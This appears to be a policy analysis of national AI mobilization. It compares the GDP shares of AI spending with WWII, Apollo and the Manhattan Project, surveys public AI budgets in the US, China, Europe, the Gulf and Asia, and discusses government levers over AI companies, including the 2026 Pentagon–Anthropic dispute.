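A rise from 2% of GDP to 10% would increase annual AI spending fivefold, or by 0.7 orders of magnitude. A rise to 40%, slightly above the wartime peak, would increase it 20-fold, or by 1.3 orders of magnitude. The table repeats the calculation for more recent starting points. The last row uses analysts' forecast, reported by Slok and colleagues, that five companies, including Oracle, will spend $1.13 trillion in 2027. It also assumes that GDP in current dollars grows by about 5%.

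| Starting point | Share of GDP | Rise to 10% | Rise to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie estimate, June 2026 | 2.0% | 5 times (0.7 orders of magnitude) | 20 times (1.3) |
| Company plans for 2026 | 2.2% | 4.5 times (0.7) | 18 times (1.3) |
| Annual rate, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% | 4 times (0.6) | 16 times (1.2) |
| Analysts' forecast for 2027 | 3.3% | 3 times (0.5) | 12 times (1.1) |

Spending even 10% of GDP would be an extraordinary effort, since the New Deal took a smaller share and the First World War a larger one. For the United States in 2026, that would be $3.3 trillion a year.

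Private growth also leaves governments less room to raise AI spending further. Chang reports that the four companies' spending nearly tripled in two years, which is growth of about 70% a year. If that continued, their spending would reach 10% of GDP in about three years and 40% in about six. A government that raised AI spending to 10% of GDP in 2027 would be bringing forward an increase that this trend would produce around 2029.

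Companies probably can't keep up that pace on their own. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the four companies and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) describe a shift from cash flow to debt financing. A state program would make the most difference if lenders became reluctant to lend while AI was still improving quickly. The government could then keep AI spending on its previous path or raise it further, and the increase over spending without the program could be several times larger than the table suggests.

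These multiples measure spending, and compute would grow by the same multiples only if chips and data centers were available at the same prices. There is already some evidence of shortages. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late.

### How the United States paid for the Second World War

In 1940, US military spending was a little under 2% of GDP, about the same share as private AI investment today. By 1944, military spending had reached 37.8%. The way the government paid for that increase shows what a similar one would require.

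Taxes covered somewhat less than half of the US cost of World War II. Before the war, only a fairly well-paid minority of Americans owed income tax. Congress extended it to most workers, and from 1943 employers withheld it from wages. The government borrowed most of the rest by selling bonds to households, companies and banks. The Federal Reserve kept this borrowing cheap by buying government debt whenever interest rates were about to rise above fixed levels. Federal debt held by the public went from a little over 40% of GDP before the war to more than 100% in 1946.

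The government needed controls as well as money to free up steel, rubber and workers for the war. Wages rose as factories hired, and without controls people would have spent them on goods made from the materials the military needed. The government rationed gasoline, tires, sugar and meat, capped prices, and stopped companies from making civilian cars in early 1942. With less to buy, households saved an unusually large part of their income and put much of it into war bonds, so rationing also helped finance the war.

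The economy also had a great deal of unused capacity. Unemployment was around 15% in 1940 and just over 1% in 1944, and real GDP grew by about three quarters over those years. Much of the military output therefore came from people and factories that had been idle, from longer hours, and from women who had not held paid jobs before.

This growth is the most important difference from the present. The next table sets GDP at 100 at the start of each mobilization and shows how much is left for other spending after four years. For the AI cases, it assumes real growth of 3.1% a year, the average since 1947 according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

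| Case | GDP after four years | Program, start to end | Everything else, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 1940 to 1944 | 177 | 2 to 67 | 98 to 110 |
| AI spending rises to 10% of GDP | 113 | 2 to 11 | 98 to 102 |
| AI spending rises to 40% of GDP | 113 | 2 to 45 | 98 to 68 |

The rest of the economy did not shrink overall during the war. Official statistics probably overstate civilian output, because price controls hid some inflation and many goods were unavailable or of poor quality, but the broad pattern is clear. With normal growth, a rise in AI spending to 10% of GDP would hold growth in the rest of the economy to about 1% a year. A rise to 40% would shrink the rest of the economy by about 30%. A peacetime government could perhaps manage the smaller rise, but the larger one would require a much greater sacrifice than Americans at home made in the war.

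AI could make the buildout easier to pay for if it raised output quickly enough, as it does in some takeoff models, but the extra growth would have to come before or during the buildout.

### Debt, employment and imports today

Federal debt held by the public was already about 100% of GDP at the end of 2025, close to where it stood after the Second World War, and the annual deficit was about 6% of GDP. If the government borrowed to pay for the whole increase in AI spending from 2.2% to 10% of GDP, the deficit would reach about 14%. The United States ran deficits twice that size during the war, but it started with much less debt, and the Federal Reserve had committed to holding interest rates down. Unlike tanks and bombers, data centers can earn revenue. A government that owned or leased out AI compute might recover part of the cost if it didn't reserve the compute for military use or research.

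Unemployment was about 4.5% at the end of 2025, so there were few idle workers to draw on. There may already be some competition for resources. Residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centers "squeezed out home building". One quarter of data can't establish that, because housing also depends heavily on interest rates. The wider economy did not look overheated. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports real growth of 4.3% at an annual rate, with consumer prices rising by 2.1%.

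Imports help explain how the economy has absorbed so much AI investment. Econbrowser notes that much AI spending goes to imported goods, so it adds less to GDP on net. In the Second World War, the United States made nearly all its own weapons and supplied its allies as well. It now buys most of its advanced AI chips from factories in Asia, so AI spending displaces less American production than its share of GDP suggests. This dependence would also limit a mobilization, because Congress can move American workers and materials toward AI but has little power to expand chip factories in Taiwan.

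### The need for an accepted emergency

Americans accepted wartime taxes and rationing because the country had been attacked and they expected the measures to end with the war. The war also made it easier to hide the Manhattan Project. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check" for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it. This was possible because the project took only about 1% of an enormous military budget. An AI program at 10% of GDP would equal more than 40% of all other federal spending, and Congress would have to debate it openly.

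Apollo is the better precedent for peacetime. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, and many Americans felt threatened. That was enough to support spending 0.4% of GDP on the program at its peak, after which funding declined quickly.

The energy crisis of the 1970s prompted a smaller federal effort than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. President Jimmy Carter called the effort to overcome it the "moral equivalent of war" in 1977, but federal spending on energy technology peaked at 0.1% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference partly to the threat, which was mainly economic, and partly to unclear goals. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb and Apollo had to land people on the Moon, while the energy program was supposed to reduce dependence on imported oil, protect the environment and produce technologies that companies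 could sell. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas energy technologies had to succeed in the market.

AI shares features with each of these programs. A race with China could supply a military threat, and the commission that advised Congress in 2024 presented it as one. The goal is much less definite than a Moon landing, because experts disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence. Most of AI's customers are private.

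Those customers also allow AI spending to grow without an emergency. Railroad investment reached 6% of GDP in peacetime because investors expected to profit from it. If AI companies' revenues keep growing, their spending could pass that level without a national project, though reaching a wartime share of GDP would almost certainly require a war or a similar emergency.

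## What governments committed to AI from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, political leaders announced AI investments worth well over a trillion dollars, but companies and private investors are supplying most of that money. Governments' own AI budgets are much smaller. Among the larger economies, only South Korea's comes close to the 0.4% of GDP that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year.

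### What counts as public money

The strictest measure counts only money that a legislature has appropriated or an agency has spent. It excludes budget requests because legislatures often reduce or reject them. Multi-year totals overstate annual funding unless they are divided by the number of years.

Loans and guarantees cost a government much less than their headline amounts, because most borrowers repay. The US budget records only the expected cost. For example, the Office of Strategic Capital in the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has authority to lend up to $200 billion for projects important to national defense. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $20 billion to support that lending, or ten cents per dollar. A loan can still make a large difference if no private lender would have offered it.

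With tax relief, companies spend their own money and later pay less tax. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that state tax incentives add about $338 million to the roughly $10 billion lifetime value of a typical 100-megawatt data center in the United States. Federal bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately, adds another $61 million. Together they add about 4%, which is useful to a developer but unlikely to determine whether the industry builds.

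State banks and investment funds are harder to classify. They expect a return on their loans and share purchases, so these are not simply subsidies, but officials influence where the money goes. Leaving them out would greatly understate the public effort in China and the Gulf states.

People sometimes mistake private investment for public spending because a politician announces it. The best-known case is Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion of data centers for OpenAI over four years. President Donald Trump presented it at the White House in January 2025, but the federal government put no money into it. The only state money came from the government of Abu Dhabi, which backs the investment company MGX, one of the first shareholders along with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.

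At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe raised money from investors and banks to construct the buildings. Oracle leases them and supplies the chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the compute. By December 2025 the site was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief had suggested that the government might guarantee some of the debt for AI chips. After criticism, chief executive Sam Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

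Stargate's planned spending averages $125 billion a year, or almost 0.4% of US GDP. If it were counted as public spending, the United States would appear to already have an AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### American chips, science and data centers

Congress has given the most money to chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion over about five years, including $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research. It also created a 25% tax credit for chip plants, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025.

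The Commerce Department awarded most of the CHIPS Act grants in 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, received up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona. It later raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, and the grant would cover at most 4% of that. Intel received a larger award, and the Trump administration converted much of it into shares in the company. The act also supports memory chips and chips for cars and weapons, so only part of the money helps AI.

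The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the federal program most like a national project, at least as officials describe it. Trump launched it in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The White House compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by IFP, a think tank that supports the program, objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis has 26, ranging from fusion power to digitizing old nuclear records.

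IFP counts $320 million in Department of Energy awards for a shared platform of data, models and computing, and another $294 million for research teams. Most of this money comes from the department's regular budget, although a 2025 law added $265 million for AI in civilian science and nuclear security. In October 2026, the department awarded a further $159 million for large projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). These awards completed a first-year group of 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

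Some of the October money may be part of the $294 million round, so total awards in the first year were between about $0.6 billion and $0.9 billion. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of a Manhattan-scale budget, and is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Companies have given Genesis more than the government has, pledging $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). They probably value the credits at the price they charge customers, which would overstate what the gift costs them. Even so, some of the support for this supposed Manhattan Project flows from industry to the government.

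For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would help pay for three AI supercomputers at national laboratories: Lux, Equinox and Solstice. Solstice, which Nvidia and Oracle are helping to build, is supposed to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents. Solstice would be large for a public laboratory, but OpenAI was already using about seven times as much compute in December 2025.

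Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the $1.2 billion would come from money Congress had provided for hydrogen projects. The administration also wants to cut the Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's physics research, by $1.1 billion to $7.14 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The request for all programs under the department's science chief rises by only $116 million, to $8.38 billion (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*), so AI would gain mainly at the expense of other research.

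The House has signaled that it won't provide the $1.2 billion, IFP reports. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, denies that his office is diverting research funds to the program. The 2027 request would favor AI and cut funding for most other fields.

The US government also supports data centers with land and loans, which cost taxpayers relatively little. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The developers are supposed to pay for construction and power. The same month, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to offer large data center projects loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives, but a president can't appropriate new money for them. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation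 $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity.

Federal land may be worth more to companies than its price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost the 100-megawatt data center in their analysis $543 million, well above the value of state tax incentives. If a federal site lets a company start a year earlier, the government has given the company a large benefit while spending little.

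### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

Until recently the Pentagon spent little on AI relative to its budget, requesting $1.8 billion for fiscal 2025. In July 2025 it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though the companies may receive much less.

The fiscal 2027 request is far larger. The Department of War wants $46.0 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a classified program called AI-Enabled Deterrence, and $0.5 billion for smaller AI projects. The infrastructure would include large computing centers at home and abroad, and portable ones for use in the field. The government would own much of it, and contractors would own and operate some. The department argues that its current practice of having separate offices buy chips as they need them is inefficient and unaffordable.

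Together the three items cost $48.9 billion, or 0.15% of GDP, a little over a third of the Manhattan Project's share. However, MeriTalk describes the $46 billion infrastructure program as a multi-year effort. Spread over five years, it would come to about $9 billion a year, or 0.03% of GDP. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the full $48.9 billion would pay for about one gigawatt-scale data center.

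News reports give several other totals for the same request. MeriTalk's $58.5 billion includes command and control systems as well as the infrastructure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* takes its figure from the procurement budget, which excludes research and development. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covers supercomputers and the facilities to run them, which are probably part of the $46 billion. Adding these figures together would count some of the money twice.

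The Pentagon also wants $54.6 billion for a group that develops autonomous weapons, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Only $1 billion of this is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Most of the remaining $53.6 billion would buy drones, defenses against enemy drones and supply bases. The Pentagon assigns only $4.5 billion to the software and control systems that let drones work together. The program would make the military more autonomous but add little to the compute available for developing AI.

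All of the $46 billion is in a $350 billion package separate from the regular defense budget. Republicans hoped to pass the package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the package had stalled by mid-November 2026. House Republicans had proposed only $60 billion for defense, the Senate had not voted on a plan before the midterm elections, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027.

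Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation package* (2026). He thought any smaller bill would have to pay for operations in Venezuela and Iran.

Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their regular defense bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $9.4 billion for missile defense, $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters and an additional $3 billion for the autonomous weapons group. It also includes $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, much of which the Pentagon had apparently requested in the package. If all of the munitions money was part of that request, only about $10 billion of the $69 billion would remain for everything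 else, so the Senate bill could fund at most a fraction of the AI infrastructure.

The war with Iran has used up large stocks of munitions, and lawmakers are funding their replacement first. A military emergency can therefore reduce the money available for AI, unless the government sees AI as the answer to it.

### China's funds, subsidies and computing centers

Chinese state support for AI is spread across investment funds, state banks, state-owned companies and local governments, so no single budget covers it. The largest fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, which invests in the chip industry. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, puts its investment at close to $100 billion. It raised that money in three rounds starting in 2014, an average of about $8 billion a year. The third round, in 2024, raised ¥344 billion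 ($48 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors.

In January 2025 China's Big Fund helped set up a ¥60 billion ($8 billion) fund for AI companies. Some of that money comes from the Big Fund's third round, so adding the two would overstate the total. The government is also setting up a venture capital fund that it hopes will attract ¥1 trillion over 20 years, partly from private investors, but AI is only one of the fields it covers.

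China's local governments concentrate on data centers. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), more than 30 cities were developing AI computing centers in late 2025. The central government encourages cities to build somewhat ahead of demand. Technology firms and state-owned companies lead the projects. Some western provinces reportedly cover up to half the electricity costs of large centers that use Chinese chips. Many sites in the west still provide ordinary computing and storage instead of advanced AI computing.

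At first local governments rewarded data centers for choosing Chinese chips. Now any center that receives state support has to use them, even if it must replace foreign chips in a project already under way. This gives Chinese chipmakers a reliable market, but AI developers probably lose some performance in the short run because the best Nvidia chips are faster. Officials would let data centers use whatever chips they could get if their only goal were to train the best possible model next year.

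Tao reports that the research firm IDC projected China's AI computing capacity would reach 1,037 exaFLOPS (about 10²¹ operations per second at 16-bit precision) by the end of 2025, equivalent to about a million H100s. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the time, according to Epoch AI, although the two estimates use different methods and levels of precision. IDC expected China's capacity to grow about 39% a year, reaching 2,782 exaFLOPS by 2028. A country mobilizing for AI would presumably expect much faster growth, unless it couldn't get the chips.

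Estimates of the state's share of Chinese AI investment are rough. In mid-2025 Bank of America analysts forecast that AI capital spending in China would reach ¥600–700 billion ($84–98 billion) that year, with about ¥400 billion ($56 billion) coming from the government and $24 billion from the big internet companies. The state's share would then be 57% to 67%.

The government's part would be about 0.3% of China's GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's share of U.S. GDP. The estimate depends on how analysts classify state-owned telecom companies and local investment funds, which raise some of their money commercially. The state's share may also have fallen since then, because Alibaba, ByteDance and other private companies have increased their spending. In early 2025, Alibaba alone planned to invest ¥380 billion ($53 billion) over three years.

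China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this approach. The Communist Party's recommendations, published in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies, and for the use of AI throughout the economy. They set no total for AI spending.

China's government has published more definite goals for adoption. Its "AI+" policy, which the cabinet issued in August 2025, calls for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes these targets as vague and hard to measure, but they show how important widespread AI use is to the government.

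### AI 2027's prediction about centralization

In AI 2027, China starts to pool its AI companies' research and send most of its new chips to one site in mid-2026. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that this had begun.

Several companies still compete to build the best Chinese model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and scheduled its weights for public download later that month. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish the weights of leading models. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Chinese government would be unlikely to let companies publish these weights if it regarded the models as the core of a secret national effort.

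China's compute also remains dispersed, with new data centers in dozens of cities. Rhodium Group reports that the country's leading developers have repeatedly complained of a shortage. Some rent chips abroad, and others use smuggled ones. In the AI 2027 scenario, the government largely solves this problem for one company by taking chips from the others. China's actual government has instead used cheap electricity and purchasing rules to increase the domestic supply of chips.

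The scenario was right about the pressure that might lead to centralization. US export controls keep Chinese developers short of compute, and Zhipu's founder told employees in July 2026 that the company was still pursuing artificial general intelligence. Rhodium Group expects China to have models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos within months, and thinks this could lead the government to regulate the most advanced models more strictly. Stricter regulation would give officials more control, but it wouldn't necessarily merge companies or pool their chips.

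Some centralization may have happened in secret. Chinese companies could share research without announcing it, and the military may have its own projects. Moving most of China's new chips to one site would be much harder to hide, because satellites could see the construction and other companies would receive far fewer chips. The scenario's prediction for mid-2026 seems to have been wrong, but the concentration takes about a year in the scenario, so China might only be late.

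### Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission promised to add €50 billion. The public part includes a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU and its member states would pay up to about a third of the construction costs.

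In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories, but it then postponed its formal call for proposals, and no construction had begun by June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. Until gigafactories open, the EU's main contributions are about €1 billion a year for AI research and a supercomputer program that will cost about €10 billion from 2021 to 2027.

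France announced €109 billion of AI investment in the same month as InvestAI. Most of the money comes from private and foreign investors, including funds from the United Arab Emirates. The French government's national AI strategy costs about €2.5 billion over five years. The state investment bank Bpifrance also plans to invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029.

In June 2025, the British government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan over about four years. It separately promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, a project it had shelved the year before. When Trump visited in September 2025, American technology companies pledged £31 billion of investment, mainly in AI, more than ten times the two government commitments combined.

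Government commitments are hardest to measure in the Gulf states, because the biggest investors there belong to governments or ruling families. Humain, the main Saudi AI company, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund. An agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At the same time, Saudi Arabia announced more than $80 billion of AI investments through agreements between companies. Egan, who describes both deals, notes that many details remained open.

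At Epoch AI's cost estimate, one gigawatt of data centers would cost about 8% of the UAE's GDP. If the UAE paid for one gigawatt in a year, its spending would be larger relative to its economy than the New Deal's was. It probably won't have to, because American companies are expected to use and pay for most of the capacity. Neither country publishes an annual figure for state spending on AI.

In November 2024, Japan announced at least ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) of support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, including subsidies, investments and loan guarantees. Japan's economy ministry has about ¥1.2 trillion ($8 billion) for chips and AI in fiscal 2026, nearly four times the amount in the previous year's initial budget. Part of that increase is a change in accounting, because Japan used to pay for most of this support through supplementary budgets. Much of the money goes to chip factories and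 about a third to AI development, including robots.

South Korea tripled its AI budget to about ₩9.9 trillion ($7 billion) in 2026. President Lee Jae-myung had proposed slightly more, with ₩2.6 trillion to spread the use of AI in industry, public services and daily life, and ₩7.5 trillion to train people and build infrastructure. His plan included 15,000 advanced chips, which would bring the government's total to 35,000. South Korea is also setting up a ₩150 trillion fund for strategic industries, half of it private money, that will lend and invest about ₩30 trillion in AI over five years.

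India's main program, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹103.7 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years. The government uses some of it to subsidize chip rental for researchers and startups. In late 2025 Amazon, Google and Microsoft announced plans to invest $67.5 billion in India over four or five years, though not all of Amazon's share is for AI.

### Annual public spending compared

The table spreads the spending of multi-year programs evenly over their length and uses approximate exchange rates and GDP. In the fourth column, 100% means the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project. The first US row combines about $3 billion for civilian AI research, including most of Genesis, with about $2 billion for defense. US private investment is Epoch AI's estimate for data centers and computers within the country, 1.4% of GDP, or about $460 billion. The Chinese private figure, about $42 billion,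 is what remains of Bank of America's higher forecast after subtracting government spending. For Europe and India, private investment means corporate pledges, which companies may not fulfill, and the French figure assumes that companies invest the €109 billion over five years.

| Country and program | Public money per year | Share of GDP | Compared with 0.4% of GDP | Compared with private AI investment |
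|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, AI research and defense AI | $5 billion | 0.015% | 4% | 1% |
| United States, including the CHIPS Act | $16 billion | 0.05% | 12% | 3% |
| United States, Pentagon's 2027 AI request if approved and spent in one year | $49 billion | 0.15% | 37% | 11% |
| China, Big Fund only | $8 billion | 0.04% | 10% | 19% |
| China, all government AI investment (2025 forecast) | $56 billion | 0.29% | 72% | 133% |
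| EU institutions and joint supercomputer program | $3 billion | 0.01% | 3% | 8% |
| France | $0.6 billion | 0.02% | 4% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | $0.9 billion | 0.02% | 6% | 9% |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Japan, chips and AI | $8 billion | 0.18% | 45% | No comparable figure |
| South Korea | $7 billion | 0.37% | 90% | No comparable figure |
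| India | $0.25 billion | 0.006% | 2% | 2% |

The rows cover different things. Japan's total is mostly for chips, while South Korea's includes training and adoption. The broad Chinese estimate includes investments that may earn a profit, and the American figures leave out tax relief. Differences of a few hundredths of a percent therefore mean little, but the gap between China and the United States is too large to be explained by definitions. The Chinese state probably supplies about half or more of China's AI investment, while the US government supplies a few percent of America's.

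The public money in the table adds up to about $90 billion a year, excluding the Pentagon's request and using the broad figures for the United States and China. Companies and governments will invest almost $1 trillion in data centers worldwide in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The public share of AI investment is smaller than these two figures suggest, because much of the $90 billion goes to chip factories, research and training instead of data centers.

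### Which commitments amount to mobilization

China comes closest to mobilization. Its government steers a large part of AI investment, pays for electricity and decides which chips state-supported data centers may use. This ambitious industrial policy has probably increased China's supply of chips and data centers. But it isn't a national project, because competing companies develop the models, and cities and provinces have their own plans.

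South Korea's AI commitment is the most impressive in budget terms, at nearly the same share of GDP as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project (0.4%). The amount, $7 billion, is still small by the standards of AI companies. It would pay for about a sixth of a gigawatt of data centers, and the government is spreading it over many purposes. The 0.4% benchmark is a good measure of political effort but a poor measure of compute unless the economy is very large.

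The Gulf states' AI spending could reach a wartime share of GDP if their sovereign wealth funds paid for the planned campuses themselves. But their aim would be mostly commercial, and they need American permission to import the chips.

US spending doesn't amount to mobilization. Genesis uses the language of a wartime project, but its budget is closer to an ordinary research program's. The CHIPS Act is a substantial investment in factories that will also make chips for many uses besides AI. The Pentagon's 2027 request would be a large step toward a national project if Congress approved it, since the government would own frontier-scale compute for the first time. Even then, it would raise total US AI investment by about a tenth for one year.

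The US government has intervened more forcefully when it didn't need Congress to appropriate money. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut the models off for everyone.

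## How a government could take over or direct AI companies

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic changed who could use two of the world's most advanced models. It cost taxpayers almost nothing and involved no chip purchases. Most ways of directing an AI company similarly give the government control, information or profits while leaving the amount of compute about the same. The table lists the main US options, roughly from least to most intrusive.

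| Route | Legal basis | What the government gets | New compute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contracts | Ordinary contracting law | Use of models on agreed terms | Only if the contract pays for new capacity | The company can refuse |
| Loans and guarantees | Defense Production Act, Title III, and other lending programs | Conditions and financial information | Yes, if private lenders would have refused | Congress controls the money |
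| Minority stakes | Negotiation, or conditions on public money | A share of profits, sometimes votes | Only if the government buys newly issued shares | Owners' consent |
| Priority orders and allocation | Defense Production Act, Title I | First place in line, perhaps a say over who uses data centers | No | Courts have rarely tested the broader powers |
| Public-private consortium | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Shared information and joint plans | Only if members or the government add money | Companies choose what to share |
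| Nationalization | Probably a new act of Congress | Ownership and full control | No | The 1952 steel ruling and the cost of compensation |

### Contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

A contract gives the government whatever the company agrees to sell. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic originally included the company's ban on using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term.

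US officials threatened Anthropic with two penalties if it did not allow the military unrestricted use of its AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). They could declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to obtain its software. Anthropic refused, and the administration apparently chose the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban over the Defense Production Act, Lawfare reported that week. The Pentagon usually applies the supply-chain-risk label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

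Anthropic's legal challenges to its designation as a supply chain risk have had mixed results. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk.

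In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a win would come after the Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products. In March, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove them within 180 days, and that period ended three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

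The dispute shows that the government can punish a company for refusing without owning any part of it, although excluding the company doesn't get the government the unrestricted model it wanted. The trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors uncertain.

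By July the White House also had a say in who received the most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing the partners in their restricted-access programs themselves, but CNBC's sources said the government now had to approve the lists. The White House calls participation voluntary, but the sources dispute this (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

### Loans and guarantees

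Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president support production needed for national defense with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Government financing can come with conditions. When Congress guaranteed up to $1.5 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1979, it required concessions from the company's workers and banks, and the government received rights to buy Chrysler shares.

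Congress keeps fairly close control of Defense Production Act money. The president must notify it before loans or guarantees exceed $50 million in total, although he can waive this in a national emergency. Purchases and subsidies above the same threshold generally need an act of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since fiscal 2020. That is about as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in one week of 2026. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, but much of that would go to chemicals, minerals and munitions.

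Officials can also consider more than military value when choosing projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration has favored projects with Republican backing, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. An AI lending program could finance data centers that private lenders wouldn't, but it could also put them where they were politically useful.

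### The 2026 debate over government stakes

The administration already had a precedent for taking stakes in technology companies. Its Intel deal in August 2025 gave the government about 10% of the company but no seat on the board.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed going much further in AI, with the public owning 50% of the large companies. On June 5, 2026, a few days after Sanders made his case, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He described this as giving Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Lichtenberg links the idea to growing distrust of AI among Trump's voters. Later that month, Trump said stakes would make the public rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

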